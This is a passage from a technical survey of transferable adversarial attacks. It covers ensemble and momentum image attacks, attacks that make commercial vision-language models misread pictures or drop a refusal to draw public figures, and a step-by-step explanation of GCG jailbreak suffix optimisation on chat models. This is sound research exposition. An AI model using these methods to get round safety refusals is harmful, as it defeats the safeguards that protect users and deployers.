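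Adding momentum to the attack raised untargeted success on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, using images made on Inception-v3 with pixel changes limited to 16 on the 0–255 scale. Dong and colleagues suggest that steadier steps carry the image past holes like the one in VGG-16. They also mention a simpler explanation, that steps in a consistent direction produce a larger total change within the same limit.

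They then combined momentum with several sources and compared averaging the losses, the probabilities and the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Averaging logits worked best throughout. With three sources and Inception-v3 as the victim, its success rate was 87.9%, against 83.3% for probabilities and 81.9% for losses. Targeted transfer remained difficult even with six sources and a limit of 48, three times the usual one. An ordinary held-out network predicted the target label only 11% to 18% of the time, and networks trained to resist adversarial examples did so less than 1% of the time.

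Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, varied the image instead of the network. At each step, with a probability of one half, they enlarged the current image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random positions before computing the gradient. This makes the attack less likely to produce a pattern that fools the source model only at one exact alignment of pixels. The success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 rose from 20.8% to 53.8%, and to 78.9% when they added momentum. More recently, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports further gains over a range of momentum attacks.

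The number of source models has also grown. A different group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, made targeted images on up to 64 classifiers with a perturbation limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Success on held-out classifiers rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of sources, so going from 32 sources to 64 added about as many percentage points as going from one to two. When they averaged over many sources in an ordinary momentum attack, the gradients cancelled almost completely and progress stopped, so they switched to an optimiser that favours directions common to the networks' gradients.

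### From CLIP to production vision-language models

Many commercial systems now answer questions about images in free text, without a fixed list of labels. Researchers often attack these systems using CLIP models as sources. A CLIP model has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. The scaling study used CLIP image encoders as sources and reported success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

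Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested later models and deliberately used old methods. Given several public CLIP models f, a source picture x and a target t, they solved:

maximise Σ_f cos( f(x′), f(t) ) subject to no pixel of x′ differing from x by more than ε

The target could be another picture or a short text. They summed over the source models, as in the work on ImageNet classifiers, and applied random transformations during optimisation, as Xie and colleagues had done. The usual limit ε was 8 on the 0–255 scale, and they ran 15,000 steps. The victims were GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. The attack makes these models describe the wrong picture but otherwise answer as they normally would. It does not try to make them break their rules.

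In their most systematic test, Zhang and colleagues started with photographs of ten public figures and altered each one towards each of the other nine people, making 90 images. They asked four of the models who was in each picture, leaving out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which decline to identify people.

| Victim | Named the target person (%) | Failed to name the person pictured (%) |
|---|---|---|
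| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9 | 87.8 |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4 | 95.6 |

Targeted success is still less common than untargeted success, but it is no longer rare. The right-hand column needs caution because it would also include cases where the model could not recognise the unaltered photograph.

Zhang and colleagues also tested content rules, with a clearer control. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to draw a public figure from an unaltered photograph, and accepted every request that used a computer-generated face. When the researchers altered the photographs of public figures towards computer-generated faces, the model accepted 86% of requests. In a third test, they altered eight photographs of historical events towards the text "fake news" and asked six models whether the events were real. The share of answers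 describing an event as fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

Similarity between source and victim still matters for models that match pictures with text. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, images made on one CLIP model disrupted searches between pictures and text on another CLIP model 84% to 85% of the time. On ALBEF, which is not a CLIP model, the rates were 32% and 50%, depending on the direction of the search.

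The attack on production models also failed in several predictable ways:

- With the limit reduced from 8 to 4, targeted success in the test of public figures fell almost to zero for every model.
- Visible text gave the models another source of information. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tried. It could succeed when they altered the whole screenshot, but not if the question directed the model to the text. Pictures of medicine packets needed a limit of 32.
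- Long answers could expose the attack. Grok recommended a worn-out pair of shoes over a new pair, but praised their "Air Jordan styling", which a user looking at the shoes might notice.
- The changes were not fully invisible, especially at high resolution. Some models could tell which of two pictures had been manipulated, even though they did not recognise that both showed the same person.

Success on Gemini 3.1 Pro peaked at about 10,000 optimisation steps and then fell slightly, which suggests that an image can overfit to a set of CLIP models as well as to a single network.

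Zhang and colleagues chose their source and target images by hand. They regard their success rates as a lower bound, because an attacker could test several versions through a model's public interface and post only one that works. A success rate obtained that way would reflect this testing as well as transfer.

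## Why perturbations carry over between image classifiers

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet classifiers were nearly at right angles to one another, yet untargeted adversarial images made on one classifier usually fooled the others. Some researchers explain this by how networks respond to small changes, and others by the patterns networks learn from their training data. Later experiments cast some doubt on both kinds of explanation.

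### Similar weights in nearly linear models

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly around any given image and that different networks learn similar weights. A change to the input raises a linear model's loss whenever it has a positive dot product with the gradient, so a single change can raise the loss of many models if it is large enough, even if it doesn't match their gradients. They expected the weights to be similar because learning algorithms generalise. Linear classifiers trained on different samples of the same data should learn about the same weights, and neural networks should all resemble such a classifier.

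Suppose the source and the victim are both linear models with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. The attacker moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of the sign of the source's weight. Each pixel then shifts the source's score by 0.005, for a total of 3.92. If the victim's weights match the source's on 60% of the pixels, those pixels move the victim's score the way the attacker wants, and the other 40% move it the opposite way.

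| Pixels on which the signs agree | Cosine between the weights | Shift in the victim's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the source itself) | 1 | 3.92 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Random signs | 0 on average | typically 0.14 in either direction |

The victim's shift is the source's shift multiplied by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. When 52% of the gradient signs agree, the attack does hardly better than one using random signs, which suggests that nearly perpendicular gradients should prevent transfer.

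The size of the image changes that conclusion. The shift is ρ√n in units of the typical random shift, where ρ is the cosine and n is the number of inputs. For the digit model, √n is 28, so a cosine of 0.04 gives a shift of only 1.1 units. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs, √n is about 388, so even a cosine of 0.02, typical of Liu and colleagues' networks, gives nearly 8 units. Linearity can therefore explain why a change made on one network harms another more than noise does.

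The linear explanation accounts less well for how often the victim model is fooled. With a cosine of 0.01 to 0.04 between the two models' gradients, the victim's score moves only 1% to 4% as far as the source's, assuming both models are equally sensitive. If they are also equally close to an error, a change that barely fools the source has to grow 25 to 100 times before it fools the victim. The changes that transferred well in Liu and colleagues' tests were at least 14 times as large as changes that already fooled the source, so they may have been large enough. But the linear approximation would have to hold over that whole distance, and neural networks stop being close to linear long before then. For changes this large, the similar shapes of the networks' decision regions, which Liu and colleagues mapped, probably matter more than the gradients at the starting image.

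Goodfellow and colleagues tested their linear account by checking whether different models make the same mistakes. They made adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored patterns. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. This gap supports the linear account. The RBF network also gave the linear classifier's label 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network is partly linear too. That figure is harder to interpret because some digits look alike, and any two classifiers will tend to confuse the same pairs. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes.

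Gradients can also align before a network has learned anything useful. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs, starting from different random weights, and measured the angle between their adversarial directions after every training step. The angle began near 90°, as expected for random directions with 3,072 inputs. It fell below 40° after a single step, even though the two networks saw different images in that step and were still only 50% accurate. BenShmuel traces the effect to the first layer, where the two networks' weight updates pointed in similar directions. However, the measurement counts an angle of 140° as 40°, so some pairs may have had opposed gradients. An attack on one network in such a pair would have made the other more confident of the right answer.

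### How many directions two models share

The gradient gives the single most effective direction, but weaker ones may also work. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many. Let g be the gradient of the loss, ε the largest allowed length of the change, and γ the rise in loss needed for an error. In the linear approximation, a direction works if its cosine with the gradient is at least

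α = γ / (ε · ‖g‖)

The squared cosines between g and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of those directions can have a cosine of at least α. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a set of that size exists, rounded down and capped at the number of input dimensions. For example, if a fifth of the gradient's effect is enough to cause an error, 25 perpendicular directions will each cause one. Tramèr and colleagues build such a set for several values of γ, keep the one with the most directions that actually fool the source model, and try those directions on the victim.

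For two fully connected MNIST networks, an average of 44.28 perturbation directions per digit fooled the source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time, so the errors fill a continuous region rather than separate points. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the source, and 2.24 of these also fooled the victim.

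The figure of about 25 dimensions in the paper's abstract applies only to the first pair of networks and to changes of length 5. A change of that length has a root mean square of about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the size of Szegedy and colleagues' minimal changes. Because 1/α² grows with the square of the allowed length ε, halving ε would leave only about a quarter as many directions. The result for convolutional networks matters more for photographs, and the shared space in that case was small.

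Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. Moving from a digit towards an adversarial example, they reached the source network's boundary at an average distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from it. A change of length 5 goes well past both. This explains why minimal changes rarely transfer while somewhat larger ones often do. The boundaries were also close together along random directions and along lines towards digits of another class, so the models' similarity is not limited to adversarial directions. When the second network had been trained on adversarial examples, the gap doubled to 0.63, but a change of length 5 was still large enough to cross both boundaries.

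However, two accurate but vulnerable models do not have to share their weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel alone reveals the digit, so a linear classifier cannot use them, but a quadratic classifier can compute their product, which identifies the digit perfectly. Changing the sign of this product now fooled the quadratic classifier but not the linear one, and the usual changes that fooled the linear classifier no longer worked on the quadratic one. The data are artificial, but the case shows that transfer depends on which features the two models have learned to use.

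### Fragile features in the data

Tramèr and colleagues also made a perturbation without using any model. They subtracted the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 3, then shifted each digit a distance of 4 along this difference, towards the other class. People could still easily recognise the digits, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Since this direction came from the data alone, at least some of the models' shared vulnerability must come from the data too.

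Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed this idea into a general explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is robust if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

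E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature is useful but non-robust if it helps predict the label but a small change to the image can erase or add it. An example might be a faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs than of cats. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a network for relying on such features. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a change that manipulates those shared features will affect both networks.

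To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong. They took each training image, chose a new label t, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier predicted t. They then labelled the altered image t, so an image that still plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

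In one version they chose t at random. The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader labels. In the other version t depended on the original class, so all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. The accuracies were lower, at 43.7% and 64.4%, but this result is stronger evidence because a network that had learned from the visible content of these images would mislabel every dog and score close to zero.

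Ilyas and colleagues used the same relabelled data to test transfer. They made the set using a ResNet-50 and trained five other network designs on it. When the same designs were trained normally instead, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled set. We would expect this if transfer depends on shared fragile features, but five designs is a small sample, and designs that resemble ResNet-50 could score high on both measures for other reasons.

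### Replies to the feature account

Several researchers published replies that August. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the alterations might also contain faint traces of the new class's robust features. Goh found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy on the randomly relabelled data. This weakens the random version of the experiment more than the other version, in which the visible content consistently favours the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. Wallace therefore treats the relabelled-data result as one case of the broader effect of a model learning from another model's errors.

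The reply most relevant to transfer is Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that deliberately do not transfer, by minimising

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pushes the source f towards the target label t, and the second pushes ten other networks fᵢ towards the true label y. This reverses multi-model optimisation. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial examples, with perturbations limited to 8 on the 0–255 scale, fooled the source 99.6% of the time and made a newly trained network give the target label 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's examples fooled the source 98.6% of the time but transferred only 0.8% of the time.

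Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples with their target labels scored 23.7% on the normal test set, while one trained on the non-transferring examples scored 2.5%. The second network got nearly everything wrong because it had learned to match the images' visible content to the target labels. The non-transferring examples evidently contained little that another network could use, and Nakkiran calls them "bugs" of a single classifier.

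In another demonstration, Nakkiran showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, but a network trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost all test images after a change of 0.01.

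In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support, because a new network learned nothing from the examples that failed to transfer. That reading is fair, but the experiment cannot show where the shared weaknesses come from, because Nakkiran's second term removes anything that eleven networks of the same design have in common, including quirks of the design itself. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues for treating the two kinds of example separately, and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for blind spots that belong to one particular set of weights.

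### Measuring the fit between source and victim

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, looked for quantities that predict transfer whatever its cause. They used the linear approximation again. If the attacker takes a step of length ε along the source's gradient g_s, and the victim's gradient is g_v, the victim's loss rises by about

ε · ‖g_v‖ · cos(g_s, g_v)

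The size of g_v measures how sensitive the victim is, and would matter just as much in a white-box attack. The cosine measures how well the two models' gradients align, and equals the fraction of the white-box effect that remains after transfer. In the worked example, a cosine of 0.2 reduced the shift from 3.92 to 0.78.

Their third factor is how much the source model's loss at a given point would vary if the attacker retrained the model on a different sample of data. A complicated model's loss can have many small dips and peaks that depend on the sample. An attack that reaches one of these peaks may not produce a high loss on another model.

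Demontis and colleagues tested these factors on MNIST 8s and 9s, using separate training sets for the source and the victim. For each learning method they trained a complex version and a simpler one, which usually had a heavier penalty on large weights. Complex victims were more vulnerable, and attacks transferred better from simple sources. Sources trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. The gradient cosine correlated with the ratio of the victim's error under transfer to its error under a direct attack, as the formula predicts. They found much the same pattern with Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app.

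These comparisons work only within one learning method. The complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all the victims but was not the most vulnerable. Gradient size can also mislead when a defence flattens the loss near each image, as in the gradient masking that Papernot and colleagues found. An attacker cannot compute the cosine without the victim's parameters, so it is more useful for explaining a transfer rate afterwards than for choosing a source model.

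The digit tests also help explain why decision trees failed so often in Papernot and colleagues' comparison of learning methods. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that slightly changes nearly every pixel will cross many such thresholds, whether or not the source model and the tree have learned anything similar. On the malware data, where the attacker changed only a few features, forests of such trees were much harder to fool.

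### Sources trained to resist attack

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained networks are good sources of transferable adversarial examples. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile features, so these networks should be poor sources if transfer ran only through those features. They made 2,000 adversarial photographs on each of eight source networks, four with ordinary training and four with adversarial training, changing pixel values by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. They then tested the photographs on sixteen larger networks. The table gives the average remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

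| Source of the images | Victims with ordinary training (%) | Victims with adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary training | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarial training | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Switching to an adversarially trained source lowered accuracy by only about 6 points for ordinary victim models, but by 35 points for adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained victims were fairly robust to images from ordinary sources, but that robustness largely disappeared when the source was also adversarially trained.

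Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on visible parts of an object, so attacks on them disturb features that many models use. In their example, such a network responded mainly to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded to feather texture and patches of background. A few pictures cannot establish this explanation for 36 architectures. The findings of Demontis and colleagues offer another explanation. Adversarial training tends to smooth the loss, and perturbations transfer better from models with a smoother loss. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, the shared features behind transfer need not be as fragile as those Ilyas and colleagues described.

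The adversarial training was also weak compared with the attack. Awad and colleagues trained with changes of at most 2 and attacked with changes of up to 16. A direct attack with changes of up to 5 had reduced the accuracy of these victims to between 6% and 13%, so they had little resistance at 16. The study provides little evidence about sources trained to withstand much larger changes.

An ordinary network similar in design to the victim could still be a better source than an adversarially trained one. Images made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for images made on the adversarially trained version. The gap was wider between two EfficientNets, where accuracy was 14.35% with the ordinary source and 22.90% with the adversarially trained one. An attacker who can guess the victim's design may therefore gain more from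 copying it than from using an adversarially trained source.

### Which pairs of deepfake detectors share weaknesses

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated the effect of a shared network design from that of shared training data. They trained 60 detectors to tell real faces from manipulated or generated ones, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of fake images. They altered 2,000 fakes to fool each detector, changing pixel values by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, and tested them on the other 59. An attack succeeded if a detector that had correctly classified the original fake classified the altered version as real.

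They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and CW–EOT, which averages its loss over randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image and is designed to push the image past the decision boundary by a margin. The table shows how much transfer increased, in percentage points, when the source and victim shared a characteristic and the others were held fixed.

| Shared by source and victim | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
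|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Set of fake training images | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The results for CW–EOT fit the feature account, since detectors that had learned from the same images shared more weaknesses. Pretraining still mattered after the detectors had been trained further on a different task. But with AutoAttack, the design of the network mattered about seven times as much as the fake images it had learned from, which the data alone cannot explain. The random copies in CW–EOT may cancel patterns that depend on one design's exact response to each pixel, leaving changes to features that other designs have also learned. Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or internal representations, so this remains a guess. They also trained each detector only once, so some of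 the differences between individual detectors may be due to chance.

The measured risk depended heavily on the choice of source. Averaged over all sources, transfer succeeded 7.21% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW–EOT, although both attacks fooled their own source on more than 99% of images. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as a success if any of its 118 altered versions, one per attack from each of the 59 other detectors, fooled the victim. By this measure, the average rose to 96.37%. It was still 64.48% when they excluded every source that had the victim's design or had trained on all of the victim's fake images. These higher figures show how many fakes are vulnerable to at least one source, but an attacker would need the victim's answers to find the version that works. An attacker who picks a source at random can expect the lower averages.

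## How a token suffix is optimised on a language model

All the image attacks described so far rely on changing pixel values slightly, and text allows no such change. An attacker can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to a token's embedding and take a small step along it, but the new vector will almost never be the embedding of any token, so it can't be entered as text.

Optimising the embeddings themselves is "a relatively trivial process", according to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) by Zou, Wang and colleagues, which introduced the best-known suffix attack. But public chat services do not usually accept embeddings, so an attacker must convert the optimised vectors back to text. This is difficult because replacing each vector with the nearest real token can undo the gain.

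An attacker cannot try every possible suffix. Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Changing one token at a time still leaves about 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible replacements at each step, and the attacker has to run the model on each one to find its exact effect.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that existing text optimisers could not reliably break chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Brute force found adversarial inputs in some cases where the optimisers had failed, so in those cases the optimisers were too weak. Models that also accept pictures were easy to attack through altered images. Carlini and colleagues guessed that better text optimisers would work as well as the image attacks, and Zou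 and colleagues published a better one a month later.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

The new optimiser used an approximation from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). *HotFlip* represents each symbol of a text as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the current symbol and a 0 for every other symbol in the vocabulary. In a language model, multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the same result as looking up the current token's row, but the multiplication has a gradient with respect to every entry, including the zeros.

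Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, and let E[v] be the embedding of token v. The gradient for entry v of the one-hot vector is then g · E[v]. If the current token is u, replacing it with v changes the loss by approximately

ΔL ≈ g · (E[v] − E[u])

The attacker runs the model forward once to get the loss and backward once to get g at every position. Simple multiplications then give estimates for all 640,000 replacements.

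The formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from u to v. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error depends on the distance between the two embeddings, so estimates for distant tokens can be badly wrong. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a related flaw. A token can get a good estimate simply because it is far from u, so the ranking can favour distant tokens that lie in poor directions.

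Ebrahimi and colleagues first used the method to change single characters in news articles, so that a classifier would assign the wrong topic. They combined it with beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each stage instead of one. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of articles, even when they counted only wrong labels given with at least 90% confidence. Replacing whole words was much harder. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review ought to change the predicted sentiment, so they allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and succeeded on 2% of the reviews. An attacker who adds a suffix to a request avoids this problem, because adding gibberish does not make a harmful request acceptable.

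### From estimates to exact losses

HotFlip uses the estimate to choose each swap. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) uses it only to shortlist tokens. The method picks one position, lists the k tokens with the best estimates there, runs the model with each one in that position and keeps the token that does best.

AutoPrompt was designed to study what language models had learned, not to attack them. In one test, the model RoBERTa filled in a blank after a film review, and the word it chose classified the review as positive or negative. The search found that inserting "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" before the blank led RoBERTa to classify 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt written by hand. Optimised text can therefore work well on a model without making sense to a reader.

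Zou and colleagues adapted this search into an attack that they named greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. The attacker chooses how the reply should begin, usually with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. If this opening consists of the tokens t₁ to t_H, the loss for a suffix s added to a request r is

L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | r, s)

The probability of the response's opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the request, the suffix and the tokens before it. The loss covers only the opening because many different answers would serve the attacker, and a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The opening repeats the user's request as well as saying "Sure", because a suffix could make "Sure" alone likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

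With the published settings, each step of GCG works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and list the 256 tokens with the best estimates at each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, each of which changes one token.
3. Run the model on all 512 altered suffixes to find their exact losses.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and begin the next step from it.

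GCG repeats this for 500 steps, so a full run takes 256,000 exact evaluations. Each step tests fewer than one in a thousand of the possible single-token replacements. AutoPrompt differs only in choosing one position in advance and using all of a step's evaluations there.

### One step on a toy vocabulary

Suppose the request is "Write a poem about rain", the target opening is "Sure, here is a poem", and the suffix is two exclamation marks. The model gives this opening a probability of 0.10, so the loss is −log 0.10, or 2.30. The vocabulary has six tokens with embeddings of two numbers each, and the exclamation mark sits at (0, 0). The gradient is (−0.4, −0.1) at the first position and (0.2, −0.3) at the second. The dot products give these estimated changes in the loss:

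| New token | Embedding | Estimated change at position 1 | Estimated change at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | (1, 0) | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| rhyme | (2, 1) | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| green | (−1, 1) | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| seven | (3, −1) | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| begin | (0, 2) | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The attacker shortlists the best two tokens at each position, "seven" and "rhyme" at the first and "begin" and "green" at the second. Three of these four swaps come up in the random draw, and the attacker runs the model on each:

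| Suffix | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| seven ! | 1.20 | 2.60 |
| rhyme ! | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| ! begin | 1.70 | 1.50 |

GCG keeps "! begin", which raises the probability of the opening from 0.10 to 0.22. HotFlip would have chosen "seven", the token with the best estimate, and increased the loss. "Seven" is the farthest token from the exclamation mark, where the estimate is least reliable. If AutoPrompt had picked the first position, it would have chosen "rhyme", a less effective swap. The swap to "green" might have been better than "! begin", but the attacker never tested it. The next step needs new gradients at both positions, because a token's effect depends on the tokens around it.

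### Several prompts and several models

A suffix optimised for one request may not work on another. To make a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests, each with its own target opening. They also added up the gradients used for the shortlist, after limiting each to unit length so that no single request would dominate. They got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones.

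They used several source models in the same way, by adding their losses. This resembles the multi-model optimisation of images, but the sum penalises failure on a single model more than Liu and colleagues' loss for targeted images, which rose only slightly when one network gave the target label a low probability. When the attacker adds separate logarithms, a model that gives the opening a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, however well the suffix works on the others.

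The models' gradients can be added only if the models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens from the vocabulary. This is because the gradient at each position is a list with one number per token, and each entry must refer to the same token in every model. Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna and, for one suffix, two sizes of Guanaco as well. All four are chat models built on Meta's LLaMA and share its tokenizer. Zou and colleagues then tested the finished suffixes on closed commercial models.

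Llama 3 could not be included in this sum because its vocabulary differs. It has 128,256 tokens, and *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports that these include only 60% of Llama 2's tokens. The two models may also split the same suffix at different points, so tokens at the same position may cover different letters. An attacker could still convert each candidate to text, split it into tokens separately for each model, and add the exact losses, since each loss is a single number. However, the shortlist of candidates would have to come from models with a common tokenizer.

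Gradients with respect to the embeddings cannot be added in this way even when the models share a tokenizer, because each model learns its own embeddings. Larger models also usually have longer embedding vectors.

### White-box results

Zou and colleagues tested the search on Vicuna-7B and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developers had trained it more heavily to refuse. The strictest test used 100 harmful strings from a collection in which the average length was 16 tokens. For each string, the attacker optimised a 20-token prompt to make the model output it word for word. In the second test, the attacker optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests. In the third, the attacker optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. Any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success in these last two tests, and judging this sometimes required a human.

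The GCG paper compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with two methods that optimise continuous values in place of discrete tokens, PEZ and GBDA. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes PEZ, which keeps an adjustable vector for each position. At every step, PEZ finds the real tokens nearest to these vectors, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the vectors. GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), learns a probability for every token at every position. It trains on smooth mixtures of tokens, so that gradients can be computed, and samples real tokens at the end.

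The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | Model | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Vicuna-7B | 88 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One suffix per request | Vicuna-7B | 99 | 95 | 11 | 4 |
| One suffix per request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| One suffix, unseen requests | Vicuna-7B | 98 | 98 | 3 | 6 |
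| One suffix, unseen requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84 | 35 | 1 | 0 |

The exact-string test is the best measure of the search because a program can check the result and vague compliance doesn't count. GCG and AutoPrompt used the same number of evaluations per step, so the gap between GCG's 88% and AutoPrompt's 25% comes from GCG considering every position at each step, while AutoPrompt considers only one. On Vicuna, the other two tests hardly separate the methods because almost any competent search succeeds.

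The comparison with PEZ and GBDA is less even. Zou and colleagues ran each on 16 sequences for 500 steps, a total of 8,000 sequence updates, while GCG used 256,000 evaluations. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the difference in computation.

Surprisingly, a single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of unseen requests on Llama-2, while suffixes optimised for a single request worked only 56% of the time. This may be because adding up 25 gradients cancels some of the error in the estimates. But the 84% comes from one run of a partly random search, and another run could have given a different figure.

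These results also make transfer rates harder to interpret for text than for images. An image attack under the usual perturbation limits fools its source model almost every time, so if it fails on another model, it failed to transfer. A suffix may fail on the victim because the search never found one that worked well on the source model.

### How much the gradient contributes

Li and colleagues measured how well the gradient ranks the replacements on the shortlist. They compared its ranking with the ranking by exact loss and found an agreement coefficient of 0.044, where 1 means perfect agreement and a value close to 0 means none. They tested only shortlisted tokens, so the gradient could still be useful for separating the shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary.

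In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) studied a harmless application, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. When they drew replacement tokens from the whole vocabulary, those with better gradient estimates were more likely to help. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, a token's rank hardly affected its chance of helping, although the largest improvements were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

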